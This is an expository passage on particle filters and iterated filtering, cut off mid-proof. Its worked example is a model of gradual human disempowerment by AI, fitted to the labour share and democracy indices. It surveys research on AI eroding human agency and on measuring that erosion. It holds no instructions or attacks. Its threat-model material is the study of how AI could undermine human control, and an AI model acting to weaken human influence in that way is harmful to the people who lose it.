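# Particle filters and iterated filtering for nonlinear models with few observations

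## Hidden states, noisy data and the likelihood

Particle filters are algorithms that estimate the hidden state of a randomly changing system from noisy measurements of it. Engineers first used them to track moving targets. Epidemiologists now use them to fit models of epidemics, usually through iterated filtering or particle Markov chain Monte Carlo (particle MCMC), two methods built on particle filters. Someone might also want to use them to fit a model of how AI could weaken human influence over the economy and politics. The data could be about 40 yearly figures for a country, such as the share of national income that goes to workers or a score for how democratic the country is. The model has unknown parameters, such as how strongly a loss of economic influence reduces political influence. The practical question is how much one can learn about such parameters from 40 yearly figures.

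*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the worry behind models of this kind. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they depended on human labour and thought, and that this dependence shrinks as AI replaces people. Losses in one domain would then cause losses in the others, since economic power gives influence over policy and policy shapes the economy, until people could no longer steer any of them, even without a sudden takeover. The argument is verbal. Quantifying it means working with quantities that nobody observes directly, and the statistical methods for that come mostly from engineering, ecology and the study of disease.

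### An epidemic as a state-space model

*Plug-and-play inference for disease dynamics* (He, Ionides and King, 2009) fitted a model to weekly measles reports from 20 towns and cities in England and Wales, beginning in 1950. Nobody observed the infections directly. Doctors reported cases, and their reports probably captured between half and two-thirds of the infections. The model divides each town's population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered. The sizes of these groups make up the hidden state, and the weekly count of reports is a noisy measurement of it.

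A state-space model consists of a hidden state that evolves at random and noisy measurements of that state. Much of the literature calls this a "partially observed Markov process", or POMP. King, Nguyen and Ionides (2015), in *Statistical Inference for Partially Observed Markov Processes via the R Package pomp*, build such a model from three probability densities. Here $x_n$ is the hidden state at the time of the $n$th measurement, $y_n$ is the measurement, and $\theta$ denotes the parameters.

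- The initial density $f(x_0;\theta)$ describes where the state starts.
- The transition density $f(x_n \mid x_{n-1};\theta)$ describes how the state moves from one measurement time to the next.
- The measurement density $f(y_n \mid x_n;\theta)$ describes which published figures are likely when the state is $x_n$.

Two assumptions hold these together. The next state depends on the past only through the current state, and each measurement depends only on the state at that moment. The joint density of a whole hidden path $x_{0:N}$ and a whole data series $y_{1:N}$ is then a product:

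$$f(x_{0:N}, y_{1:N};\theta) = f(x_0;\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N} f(x_n \mid x_{n-1};\theta)\, f(y_n \mid x_n;\theta).$$

Read from left to right, the formula also describes how to simulate the model, by drawing a starting state and then repeatedly moving it forward and measuring it. The second assumption may not hold for societal data. Experts who score a country's democracy too generously one year may well do the same the next year, in which case the measurement errors are not independent.

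### Two kinds of noise

The model has two sources of randomness. Process noise is random variation in how the hidden state moves from year to year. Measurement noise is the gap between the hidden state and the published figure. Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series*, use a fish stock as their example: births and deaths change the actual number of fish, while an incomplete survey changes only the count. For the labour share, a wave of strikes that wins higher pay would be process noise, and an error in the national accounts would be measurement noise. The effect of the strikes carries over into later years, whereas the accounting error, at least in the model, does not affect the next year's state.

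Leaving out one kind of noise makes the statistics much easier but can make the estimates unreliable. Bretó, He and colleagues (2009) point out in *Time Series Analysis via Mechanistic Models* that with measurement noise alone, the problem reduces to nonlinear regression. However, Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite simulations in which simpler models gave 95% confidence intervals that missed the true value up to 30% of the time. They also acknowledge that a simpler model works well when one source of noise is small and the analyst knows which one. It is hard to see how anyone would know that in advance for a democracy score. In the measles study, He and colleagues concluded that leaving out random variation in the transmission rate could severely bias the estimates of key parameters.

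### The likelihood as an integral over hidden paths

A state-space model also has two kinds of unknowns. The parameters stay fixed for the whole series, but each year adds a new state. A model with two hidden quantities, followed from a starting point through 40 years, has 82 unknown state values and perhaps half a dozen parameters. If the states and parameters are estimated together by maximising the product above, the usual guarantee that estimates improve with a longer series is hard to obtain, because the number of unknown states grows as fast as the data.

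The standard approach removes the states by integrating over them:

$$L(\theta) = f(y_{1:N};\theta) = \int f(x_{0:N}, y_{1:N};\theta)\, dx_{0:N}.$$

This is the likelihood, the probability density of the observed data given the parameter values, treated as a function of those values. The integral runs over every path the hidden state could have taken. A path contributes a lot if it is plausible under the dynamics and passes close to the data. In the example with two hidden quantities, the integral has 82 dimensions, and no one can evaluate it by brute force.

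The order of time makes it more tractable. The logarithm of the likelihood splits into one term per year,

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log f(y_n \mid y_{1:n-1};\theta),$$

and each term measures how well the model, having seen the earlier figures, predicts the next one. Each term requires an integral over the current state only:

$$f(y_n \mid y_{1:n-1};\theta) = \int f(y_n \mid x_n;\theta)\, f(x_n \mid y_{1:n-1};\theta)\, dx_n.$$

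So the problem reduces to tracking the distribution of the current state given the data so far and updating it every year. Statisticians call this filtering.

In one important case a few lines of algebra do the whole job. Suppose the state follows $x_n = \beta x_{n-1}$ plus normal process noise with variance $\sigma_p^2$, and the figure is $y_n = \alpha x_n$ plus normal measurement noise with variance $\sigma_m^2$. Suppose also that last year's state, given the data up to then, has a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $P$. Multiplying a normal variable by a constant and adding independent normal noise gives another normal variable. This year's state therefore has predicted mean $\beta m$ and predicted variance $P' = \beta^2 P + \sigma_p^2$, and the figure has predicted mean $\alpha\beta m$ and variance $S = \alpha^2 P' + \sigma_m^2$. The likelihood term for the year is that normal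 density evaluated at the published figure. Once the figure arrives, the state's distribution is still normal, with

$$\text{mean } \beta m + \frac{\alpha P'}{S}\,(y_n - \alpha\beta m), \qquad \text{variance } P' - \frac{\alpha^2 P'^2}{S}.$$

The Kalman filter, published in 1960, computes the likelihood exactly when the model is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. The distribution of the hidden state given the data so far is then also Gaussian, so the filter only has to update a mean and a variance each year.

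The argument fails at its first step when the dynamics are nonlinear. A normal distribution passed through a nonlinear function becomes skewed or two-peaked, and its mean and variance no longer describe it fully. Models of disempowerment can hardly avoid nonlinearity, because a share must stay between 0 and 1 and a feedback that strengthens as human influence falls is nonlinear by definition. The traditional remedy, the extended Kalman filter, replaces the curve with a straight line near the current estimate. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, tested it on a strongly nonlinear model over 50 time steps. The true state fell inside the filter's nominal 95% region only about 30% of the time. Their own method, the basic particle filter, represented the distribution with 500 simulated copies of the state, called particles,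 and stayed close to the true state at most steps.

An alternative to simulation is to divide the range of the state into a grid of small cells and add up probabilities cell by cell. This works well for one or two hidden quantities, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With 1,000 cells per quantity, three quantities need a billion cells. The method also needs a formula for the transition density, which many models lack.

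### Methods that need only a simulator

Consider a model that moves in daily steps while the data arrive once a year. Simulating a year is easy because it only takes running 365 steps. Writing down the density of next year's state given this year's is harder, because it involves every possible sequence of steps in between. Bretó and colleagues call a method "plug-and-play" if it doesn't need a formula for this density and works instead from the output of a program that simulates the dynamics. The basic particle filter has this property. It does need a formula for the measurement density, but that is usually simple, often a normal curve around the state.

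The Kalman filter is not plug-and-play, since it works from the model's equations and cannot run on a simulator alone. Plug-and-play methods make the model easier to change. A researcher who doubts that political influence responds smoothly to economic influence can add a threshold by editing a few lines of the simulator, without changing the statistical method. King and colleagues note that these methods require more computation, sometimes substantially more. For 40 yearly figures and a handful of hidden quantities, the extra computation should be modest, and the main limitation is how little information the data contain.

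### From the bootstrap filter to particle MCMC

Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Bayesian estimation combines the likelihood with a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, which expresses what the researcher believed before seeing the data, to give a posterior distribution proportional to $L(\theta)\,p(\theta)$. Both methods require the same integral to compute the likelihood, and they tend to agree when the series is long. When the series is short, the prior can dominate the posterior, and a Bayesian analysis may look informative even though most of the information came from the prior.

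Particle methods reached both goals in stages. The bootstrap filter, named by Gordon, Salmond and Smith in 1993, estimated states and took the parameters as known. Johansen (2023), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, points to a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same idea, and to technical reports from 1992 and 1993 by Pierre Del Moral and co-workers. In 1998, Kitagawa proposed in *A self-organizing state-space model* to append the unknown parameters to the state, so that the filter would estimate both together. However, a parameter that never changes receives no fresh random variation, so each round of selection among the particles leaves fewer distinct values of it.

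Ionides, Bretó and King (2006), in *Inference for nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced the first iterated filtering algorithm. It runs a particle filter over the data repeatedly while randomly perturbing the parameters, and makes the perturbations smaller on each pass. They showed that, under suitable conditions, the procedure converges to a maximum of the likelihood. The current version, IF2, dates from 2015. For Bayesian inference, Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein (2010), in *Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, put a particle filter inside a Markov chain that samples from the posterior. They proved that the chain targets the correct distribution even when the filter uses a limited number of particles.

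The 2006 paper used several hundred monthly figures for cholera deaths in Dhaka, covering several decades before 1940. Even with far more data than a series of 40 yearly figures, Ionides and colleagues found several local maxima and combinations of parameters that the data could barely separate. To reduce the problem, they treated two parameters as known and estimated the other 15 unknowns.

### Identifiable and estimable

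Data may fail to separate different values of a parameter because the parameter is not identifiable, or because it is identifiable but not estimable. *Think before you fit* (2025) defines a parameter as identifiable if different values of it always lead to different probability distributions for the data. Identifiability is a property of the model, and amounts to whether unlimited data would determine the parameter's value. A parameter is estimable if the available data are enough to estimate it precisely.

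The linear model above is not identifiable. Doubling every value of the hidden state and the standard deviation of the process noise, while halving $\alpha$, leaves the distribution of the published figures unchanged, so the two versions would fit a series of any length equally well. The analyst has to fix one of the quantities by convention, for instance by setting $\alpha = 1$. A model of "human influence" has this problem because human influence has no natural unit.

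Failures of estimability are harder to spot, because the model's algebra doesn't reveal them. *Assessing Ecosystem State Space Models* (2021) classes such parameters separately as "identifiable but not estimable" and attributes the problem to a lack of information in the data. Campbell and Lele (2013), in *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning*, describe a case from nylon production. Two parameters determined how a chemical equilibrium shifted with temperature, but the experiments covered only a narrow range of temperatures. Near the best fit, the two estimates had a correlation above 0.995, so the data determined a combination of the parameters but barely constrained either one individually. An analyst studying a country where automation barely changed for 40 years would have the same problem, however good the measurements.

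The length of the series also matters. In the linear model with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the hidden state is a random walk, and each yearly change in the published figure equals the year's process noise, plus this year's measurement error, minus last year's. The changes have variance $\sigma_p^2 + 2\sigma_m^2$, and successive changes have covariance $-\sigma_m^2$. An infinitely long series would determine both variances, so the two kinds of noise are identifiable. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation 0.4 times that of the process noise, the correlation between successive changes is $-0.16/1.32$, or about $-0.12$. Forty figures give 39 changes, and a correlation estimated from them has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{39}$, or 0.16, so the analyst could not tell this series from one without measurement noise. Reducing the standard error to a third of the correlation's size would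 take about 600 years of data.

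## Writing the societal model and choosing the annual series

Fitting a model of disempowerment starts with writing down how a loss of human influence in one part of society affects the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe several such links between the economy, culture and the state. The clearest involves taxes. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs those citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative, so it has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If AI systems come to produce most of the output, the government can fund itself from AI profits, much as some states do from oil, and it has less reason to do either. Companies that gain from replacing workers can also lobby for rules that make replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues fit no model, so the strength of each link and the speed at which losses spread are still unknown.

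### Formal models so far

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers who can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would take away this power. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

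In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, the size metric stays the same because there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one of them consists entirely of people. The model also covers a route in which people keep their votes but AI systems select the options they vote on. This route ends with a single minimal coalition deciding everything.

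The metrics suit a committee with written rules. Applying them to a whole economy would require working out each year who can settle which decisions, and no such record seems to exist. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says the team is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Such audits could start a time series but could not provide data for earlier years.

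The model in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closer to one that yearly data could inform. Its main variable is the capacity of human institutions to contest and change AI recommendations. Each year this capacity shrinks by 8% times the share of decisions that institutions have delegated, and by another 9% if it goes unused. If institutions delegate every decision and never use the capacity, it halves in under four years. Sahoo took both rates from studies of outsourcing, skill loss and organisational forgetting. The results depend heavily on these rates. The point of no return comes after 8 to 12 years with the fastest rates Sahoo tried, and after 40 to 50 years with the slowest.

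Sahoo also compares the model with US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, which by Sahoo's classification fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The decline is consistent with the model, but also with many other explanations. The classification is also doubtful, because the same comparison puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending before the financial crisis, but $150 billion was only a small fraction of the federal budget.

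Other recent models concern human thinking more than human power. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliance on AI might change fluid and crystallised intelligence (roughly, reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge). *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) uses three differential equations to model a feedback loop between human cognitive capacity, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI models. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) combines agency, wellbeing and economic stability into a welfare score, with parameters from published studies.

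*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) comes closest to estimation from a time series. Its model assumes that people gain capability by practising and lose it by delegating. The authors fitted a learning rate and a forgetting rate to seven average mathematics scores from PISA, the international school assessment, covering 2003 to 2022, with the spread of smartphones and mobile internet as a proxy for delegation. The fitted curve explained 92% of the variation in the scores, but the data barely constrained the learning rate. Its profile likelihood, the best likelihood attainable for each fixed value of the parameter, was flat from 0.0001 to 0.1. They got a usable interval, from 0.008 to 0.038, only when they pooled 102 scores from 15 countries.

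Park and colleagues call the learning rate "unidentifiable" from the single series. More varied data resolved the problem, so the rate was identifiable but not estimable. Even the pooled interval is probably too narrow, because the fit used nonlinear least squares on a model without process noise. Such a fit treats every departure from the curve as an independent error, even one caused by a lasting change in a country's schools. As this case shows, a curve can pass close to every point even when the data barely constrain one of the two rates that generate it.

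### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or standing tend to organise, and organised resistance can slow a technology or change how it spreads. Jedlička's examples range from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, but many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

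Kulveit and colleagues had already partly answered this. Strikes and protests work because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, police and soldiers. As AI replaces these people, the same protest puts less pressure on employers and governments, and automated surveillance may prevent it altogether. Asking the state for protection can also backfire. If citizens come to live on payments that the state finances from AI profits, the state gains leverage over them.

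This reply is convincing for a late stage, when AI already does most of the work, but weaker for the early years, when workers and officials could still use their leverage to redirect the change. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing and the relative strength of two opposing forces. A model meant to test the thesis has to include both forces.

### A small model with two hidden states

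The running example is a small model invented for illustration. It has two hidden states, both between 0 and 1. $E$ is human economic influence, and $P$ is political responsiveness, meaning how far government responds to its citizens. The model omits culture and treats $A$, an index of how much society relies on AI, as known.

To keep $E$ and $P$ between 0 and 1, the model moves them on the logit scale, $x = \log\frac{E}{1-E}$ and $z = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where any value is possible. The yearly steps are

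$$x(t+1) = x(t) - \alpha A(t) + \beta\,(P(t) - P_0) + \sigma_x\,\varepsilon_x(t),$$

$$z(t+1) = z(t) + \rho\,(z_0 - z(t)) + \gamma\,(E(t) - E_0) + \sigma_z\,\varepsilon_z(t),$$

and the published figures are

$$y_E(t) = E(t) + \tau_E\,\nu_E(t), \qquad y_P(t) = P(t) + \tau_P\,\nu_P(t).$$

The symbols $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ stand for independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The letters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not have the same meanings here as in the linear example.

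- The term $\alpha A$ is the yearly push of AI on economic influence. A positive $\alpha$ means that reliance on AI lowers it.
- The coupling $\beta$ carries politics into the economy. If government responds less to citizens than it used to ($P$ below $P_0$), a positive $\beta$ lowers economic influence, for example through weaker labour law.
- The recovery rate $\rho$ pulls politics back towards its old level. With $\rho = 0.1$, a tenth of the gap in $z$ closes each year.
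- The coupling $\gamma$ carries the economy into politics, as in the argument about taxes.
- The standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_z$ set the size of the process noise, which here includes the effects of recessions and elections.
- The standard deviations $\tau_E$ and $\tau_P$ set the size of the measurement noise.

AI affects politics only through the economy in this model. Automated policing or AI-written propaganda would need a further term in the second equation.

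If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both positive, losses reinforce each other. For illustration, suppose that $E_0 = 0.65$, $P_0 = 0.80$, $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$. If $E$ drops to 0.55, the next value of $z$ falls by 0.05 and $P$ falls to 0.792. A year later, the fall in $P$ lowers $E$ by another 0.1 percentage points. These yearly changes are small, but they accumulate. If $E$ stayed at 0.55, $P$ would eventually settle near 0.71.

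The long-run behaviour follows from a linear approximation. Near the early averages, a small change in $x$ changes $E$ by $s_E = E_0(1-E_0)$ times as much, and a small change in $z$ changes $P$ by $s_P = P_0(1-P_0)$ times as much. Without AI or noise, a deviation from the averages eventually grows or shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ each year, where $\lambda$ is the larger solution of

$$(\lambda - 1)(\lambda - 1 + \rho) = \beta\gamma\, s_E s_P.$$

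Whenever $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both positive, the right-hand side is positive and $\lambda$ exceeds 1. With the numbers above, $\lambda$ is about 1.058, so a deviation doubles roughly every 12 years. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 lengthens the doubling time to about 25 years. Political recovery slows this growth but cannot stop it, because the first equation has no term that restores economic influence. A chance rise in $E$ would grow in the same way as a fall.

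This property matters for Jedlička's objection. A recovery term $\kappa\,(x_0 - x(t))$ in the first equation, with $x_0$ the logit of $E_0$, would stop the spiral if $\kappa\rho$ exceeded $\beta\gamma s_E s_P$, which here requires $\kappa$ above about 0.09. The running example omits this term to save a parameter and therefore favours the thesis. If both couplings are positive, the data can affect only the spiral's speed. The model can still represent resistance through the signs of the couplings. If $\gamma$ is negative, for instance, people who lose economic ground push harder and make government more responsive, and with a positive $\beta$ the loop then corrects itself.

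The model is nonlinear because S-shaped curves turn $x$ into $E$ and $z$ into $P$, and these curves appear in both coupling terms and in the measurements. A given step in $z$ moves $P$ most when $P$ is 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. As $P$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the effect of each further step in $z$ on the economy grows by more than half, and below 0.5 it shrinks again. The curve for $E$ is almost straight over the range that the US labour share has covered since the 1980s, so an extended Kalman filter might well handle $E$ on the historical data. Those data contain little information about what happens once influence has fallen much further.

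The model has eight parameters to estimate: $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\rho$ and the four noise standard deviations. The initial states $x(0)$ and $z(0)$ are also unknown, so if two indicators cover 40 years, there are 80 published figures from which to estimate ten unknowns. The analyst fixes $E_0$, $P_0$ and $z_0$ at averages from the early years, partly out of necessity. $E_0$ and $z_0$ enter the second equation only through the constant $\rho z_0 - \gamma E_0$, so no amount of data could separate them. Estimating $P_0$ would amount to adding a constant drift to the first equation.

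### The labour share as an indicator of economic influence

The labour share is the obvious indicator for $E$. Modelling it as $E$ plus noise also gives human influence a unit, since it has no natural one. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US labour share in the nonfarm business sector was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level in a quarterly series that begins in 1947. Annual averages of this series cover the 79 complete years from 1947 to 2025.

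The labor share is published as a single number, so its revisions are the most direct guide to its error. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that it had become 53.7% by June. For the second quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In November the Bureau called 53.0% the lowest level in the series, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards by then.

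Revisions of a few tenths of a point are similar in size to the yearly movement. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, which implies an average fall of about 0.4 points a year since then. The model also assumes that errors are independent from year to year, but they are not, since the update behind the November release changed figures back to 2021.

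The definition matters more than the revisions. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department measure for the same quarter that is 3.4 points lower. That measure divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income for the whole economy, while the Bureau's business measures leave out general government, households and nonprofit institutions. Because the model is mostly about changes, a constant gap between two definitions would do little harm, but a gap that widens or narrows could look like a change in human influence. An analyst should therefore use one complete series from one release and not join figures from different accounts.

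A harder problem is that the labour share was falling long before anyone relied on modern AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites Bureau data showing a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, although Kulveit and colleagues, using another data set, describe the share as stable at around 60% for over a century. Economists have attributed the decline to earlier technology, globalisation, dominant firms, weaker unions and an ageing population. With $A$ at zero and politics near its early average, the running example predicts no change in $E$. It can fit the decline only as accumulated process noise or as an effect of politics.

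The labour share's fall from 67.8% to 58.4% over 32 years is a change of 0.41 on the logit scale. For a random walk to produce a fall that large as a two-standard-deviation event, $\sigma_x$ must be about 0.036 a year, or roughly 0.9 points of labour share. Any effect of AI then has to be distinguished from random changes of that size. A drift term would absorb the older causes of the fall, but it would add a ninth parameter and assume that those causes continued unchanged after AI arrived.

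The labour share may also fall while workers become better off. The average wage equals the labour share times output per hour, so automation can raise wages if it increases output per hour by proportionally more than it reduces the labour share. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes competitive markets, and they expect wages to suffer if firms' use of market power causes the fall. In the running example, a fall in $E$ therefore shows that labour has a smaller role in the economy, but not necessarily that people can buy less. Households that own company shares or receive public transfers may also keep spending power that the labour share does not measure.

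### Democracy indices as an indicator of political responsiveness

The indices of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, are the natural candidates for $P$. They run from 0 to 1, with one value per year, and go back to 1900 or earlier for many countries. Several experts rate each country on many questions, and a statistical model combines their answers while allowing for differences in how strictly they judge. Unlike the labour share series, the indices come with a published interval for each value, which the analyst can use as a starting point for $\tau_P$. The interval reflects disagreement among experts, so it would miss an error that they all share.

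No V-Dem index measures responsiveness directly. The liberal democracy index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the executive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that democratic procedures might survive while losing their substance, with politicians formally deciding but in practice following AI advice on what to pass and how to write it. An index built around elections and rights could stay high while this happened. It could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* cites V-Dem's count of 45 countries becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 becoming more democratic. AI is unlikely to explain most of these cases, since many began years earlier.

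The whole model is annual because V-Dem publishes annual values. Quarterly labour shares would give four times as many figures for $E$ but no more for $P$, and successive quarters often share revisions.

### Very few years with AI in them

The index $A$ has the shortest history of the three. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a US Census supplement on AI in which 18% of firms used AI, firms that used it accounted for 32% of employment, and 41% of firms, weighted by employment, reported that workers used it in their tasks. Any of these figures could serve as the current value of $A$. Since only the product $\alpha A$ enters the model, choosing 0.18 would give an $\alpha$ more than twice as large as choosing 0.41. An estimate of $\alpha$ can therefore be interpreted only if the index used is known.

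ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If widespread reliance on AI began then, a 40-year series from 1986 to 2025 has $A$ close to zero for 37 years and above zero for three. Because $A$ in one year affects $x$ in the next, the 2023 value affects 2024, the 2024 value affects 2025, and the 2025 value affects 2026, which is outside the series. So only two of the yearly changes in $E$ give direct information about $\alpha$.

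Other records of AI's effects are equally short. Kandasamy reports that the layoffs US employers attributed to AI rose from 4,247 in 2023 to 54,836 in 2025, but an annual series for that period has only three points. Starting the main series in 1947 would help to estimate the couplings and the noise, provided that they have stayed constant since then, but would not help to estimate $\alpha$. Extending $A$ backwards by counting industrial robots and older software would let the model estimate the average effect of automation since the 1980s, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI being different from earlier automation.

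### AI adoption and loss of influence

Even a long and accurate record of AI use would not measure disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, notes that people who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many would say they have gained some. Boudreaux, who models the erosion of agency professionally, says in the RAND interview that using AI has in many ways increased his own agency, since he can now build apps and simulations that were once out of reach.

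For this reason the running example keeps $A$ apart from $E$ and $P$. Adoption is a possible cause of lost influence, and the sign of $\alpha$ is estimated from the data. But a single $\alpha$ averages over every kind of use. If firms first give staff AI assistants and later replace the staff, the true effect of one more point of adoption could change from helpful to harmful, while the model assumes it is constant.

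Better indicators would measure who makes the decisions. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI systems handle. A low override rate may only mean that the system is rarely wrong. As a sharper test, the online post proposes sending human overseers cases they ought to flag and checking whether they do. Kulveit and colleagues would add the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and AI's own share of GDP. None of these exists as a long annual series for a whole country, and nobody can run the overseer test for past years. An analyst who wants 40 years of data has to use indicators that statisticians and political scientists designed for other purposes.

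## Computing the likelihood with a particle filter

One can approximate the likelihood integral by simulating many complete paths of $E$ and $P$, computing the density of the published figures along each one, and averaging the results, but this works badly. King, Ionides and He (2026) explain in *Lesson 3* that a simulated path that has drifted away from the data seldom comes back, so most paths contribute almost nothing, and the number of paths required grows exponentially with the length of the series.

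A particle filter compares the simulations with the data every year and replaces those that fit badly with copies of those that fit well. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) compares results with and without this selection in a small test with ten particles. Between a series of 10 steps and one of 40, the average log density per time step fell from −2.76 to −9.86 without selection, but only from −2.47 to −2.77 with it.

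### The steps of the bootstrap filter

The bootstrap filter is the simplest particle filter. It takes a fixed set of parameter values $\theta$ and uses $J$ particles, each a pair $(x, z)$ in the running example.

1. Initialise: draw $J$ starting states from the initial density. If the analyst treats the starting state as an unknown parameter, all particles start at the same point.
2. Simulate forward: move each particle one year ahead with the model's equations, using fresh random numbers for each.
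3. Weight: give particle $j$ the weight $w_{n,j} = f(y_n \mid x_{n,j};\theta)$, the measurement density of this year's figures if that particle were the true state. In the running example this is the density of the labour share multiplied by the density of the democracy score.
4. Record the average weight, $\hat L_n = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j w_{n,j}$.
5. Resample: draw $J$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Then return to step 2 for the next year.

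After step 2, the particles are approximately a sample from the distribution of this year's state given the earlier data. The likelihood term for the year is the average of the measurement density over that distribution, so $\hat L_n$ estimates it. The product $\hat L_1 \hat L_2 \cdots \hat L_N$ estimates the whole likelihood. The program adds the logarithms of these terms instead of multiplying them, because a product of many densities can become too large or too small for the computer to store.

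### One step by hand

Suppose that five particles predict values of $E$ of 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, and that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. We ignore $P$ to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives each particle's weight, as a share of the total, for two possible published figures.

| Predicted $E$ | Weight if the figure is 0.60 | Weight if the figure is 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
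| 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. It ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to $J$, when all particles have equal weight. Here it is about 3.5 for a figure of 0.60 and about 1.2 for a figure of 0.64, so in the second case the filter relies on little more than one particle.

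This makes the estimate of the likelihood term less accurate. The average weight is 19.8 for the figure of 0.60 and 1.17 for 0.64. (The weights are densities, so they can exceed 1.) If the predictions follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as these five particles, the exact values are 21.3 and 2.17, so the filter's estimates are 7% and 46% too low. The second error is larger because most of the likelihood comes from states above 0.62, where there happen to be no particles.

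King and colleagues advise that when very few particles are consistent with the data, it often makes more sense to look for a better model than for a more elaborate filter. That seems right if it happens in many years, but a single such year is weaker evidence against the model. Under the normal distribution just described, a figure of 0.64 is only 2.1 standard deviations from its predicted value, and a deviation that large would occur about once in 30 years even if the model were correct.

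### Multinomial and systematic resampling

Multinomial resampling makes $J$ independent draws. With the weights for a figure of 0.60, the particle at 0.60 receives two copies on average but has an 8% chance of receiving none. Even when all weights are equal, multinomial resampling with large $J$ loses about 37% of the particles by chance.

Systematic resampling uses a single random number. The normalised weights are laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1. The random number sets the first point, between 0 and $1/J$, and the other points follow at intervals of $1/J$. Each particle receives as many copies as there are points in its segment. If the first of the five points is 0.12, the others are 0.32, 0.52, 0.72 and 0.92, so the particle at 0.59 receives one copy and those at 0.60 and 0.61 receive two each. Wherever the points start, the particle at 0.60 receives two or three copies. If all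 the weights are equal, each particle receives exactly one copy, so the set of particles is unchanged.

Systematic resampling is usually the better choice, but its variance is not guaranteed to be as low as that of multinomial resampling. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, prove this guarantee for stratified resampling, which draws a separate random point within each interval of length $1/J$. They give a counter-example for systematic resampling in which the particles alternate between two values. If one value should receive 75% of the copies, systematic resampling gives it either 50% or 100%, however many particles there are. They expect this problem to be rare, and shuffling the particles beforehand largely removes it. *Negative association, ordering and convergence of resampling methods* (2017) gives conditions under which resampling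 schemes converge, including results for particles sorted along a space-filling curve.

All resampling adds randomness, so many programs resample only when the effective sample size falls below $J/2$. Under this rule, the filter in the hand-worked step would keep its weights after a figure of 0.60 and resample after a figure of 0.64. If the filter does not resample, it carries the old weights into the next year, and the next likelihood term becomes a weighted average.

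Repeated resampling also leaves fewer distinct particle histories for the early years, because particles that differ in the latest year may share an ancestor several years earlier. This matters more for reconstructing how human influence changed over the whole period than for computing the likelihood.

### An unbiased likelihood with a biased logarithm

The product of average weights is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood for any number of particles, meaning that the average of the estimates over many runs of the filter would approach the exact value. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Graphical Models* (2014) contains a short proof, which for the bootstrap filter goes as follows:

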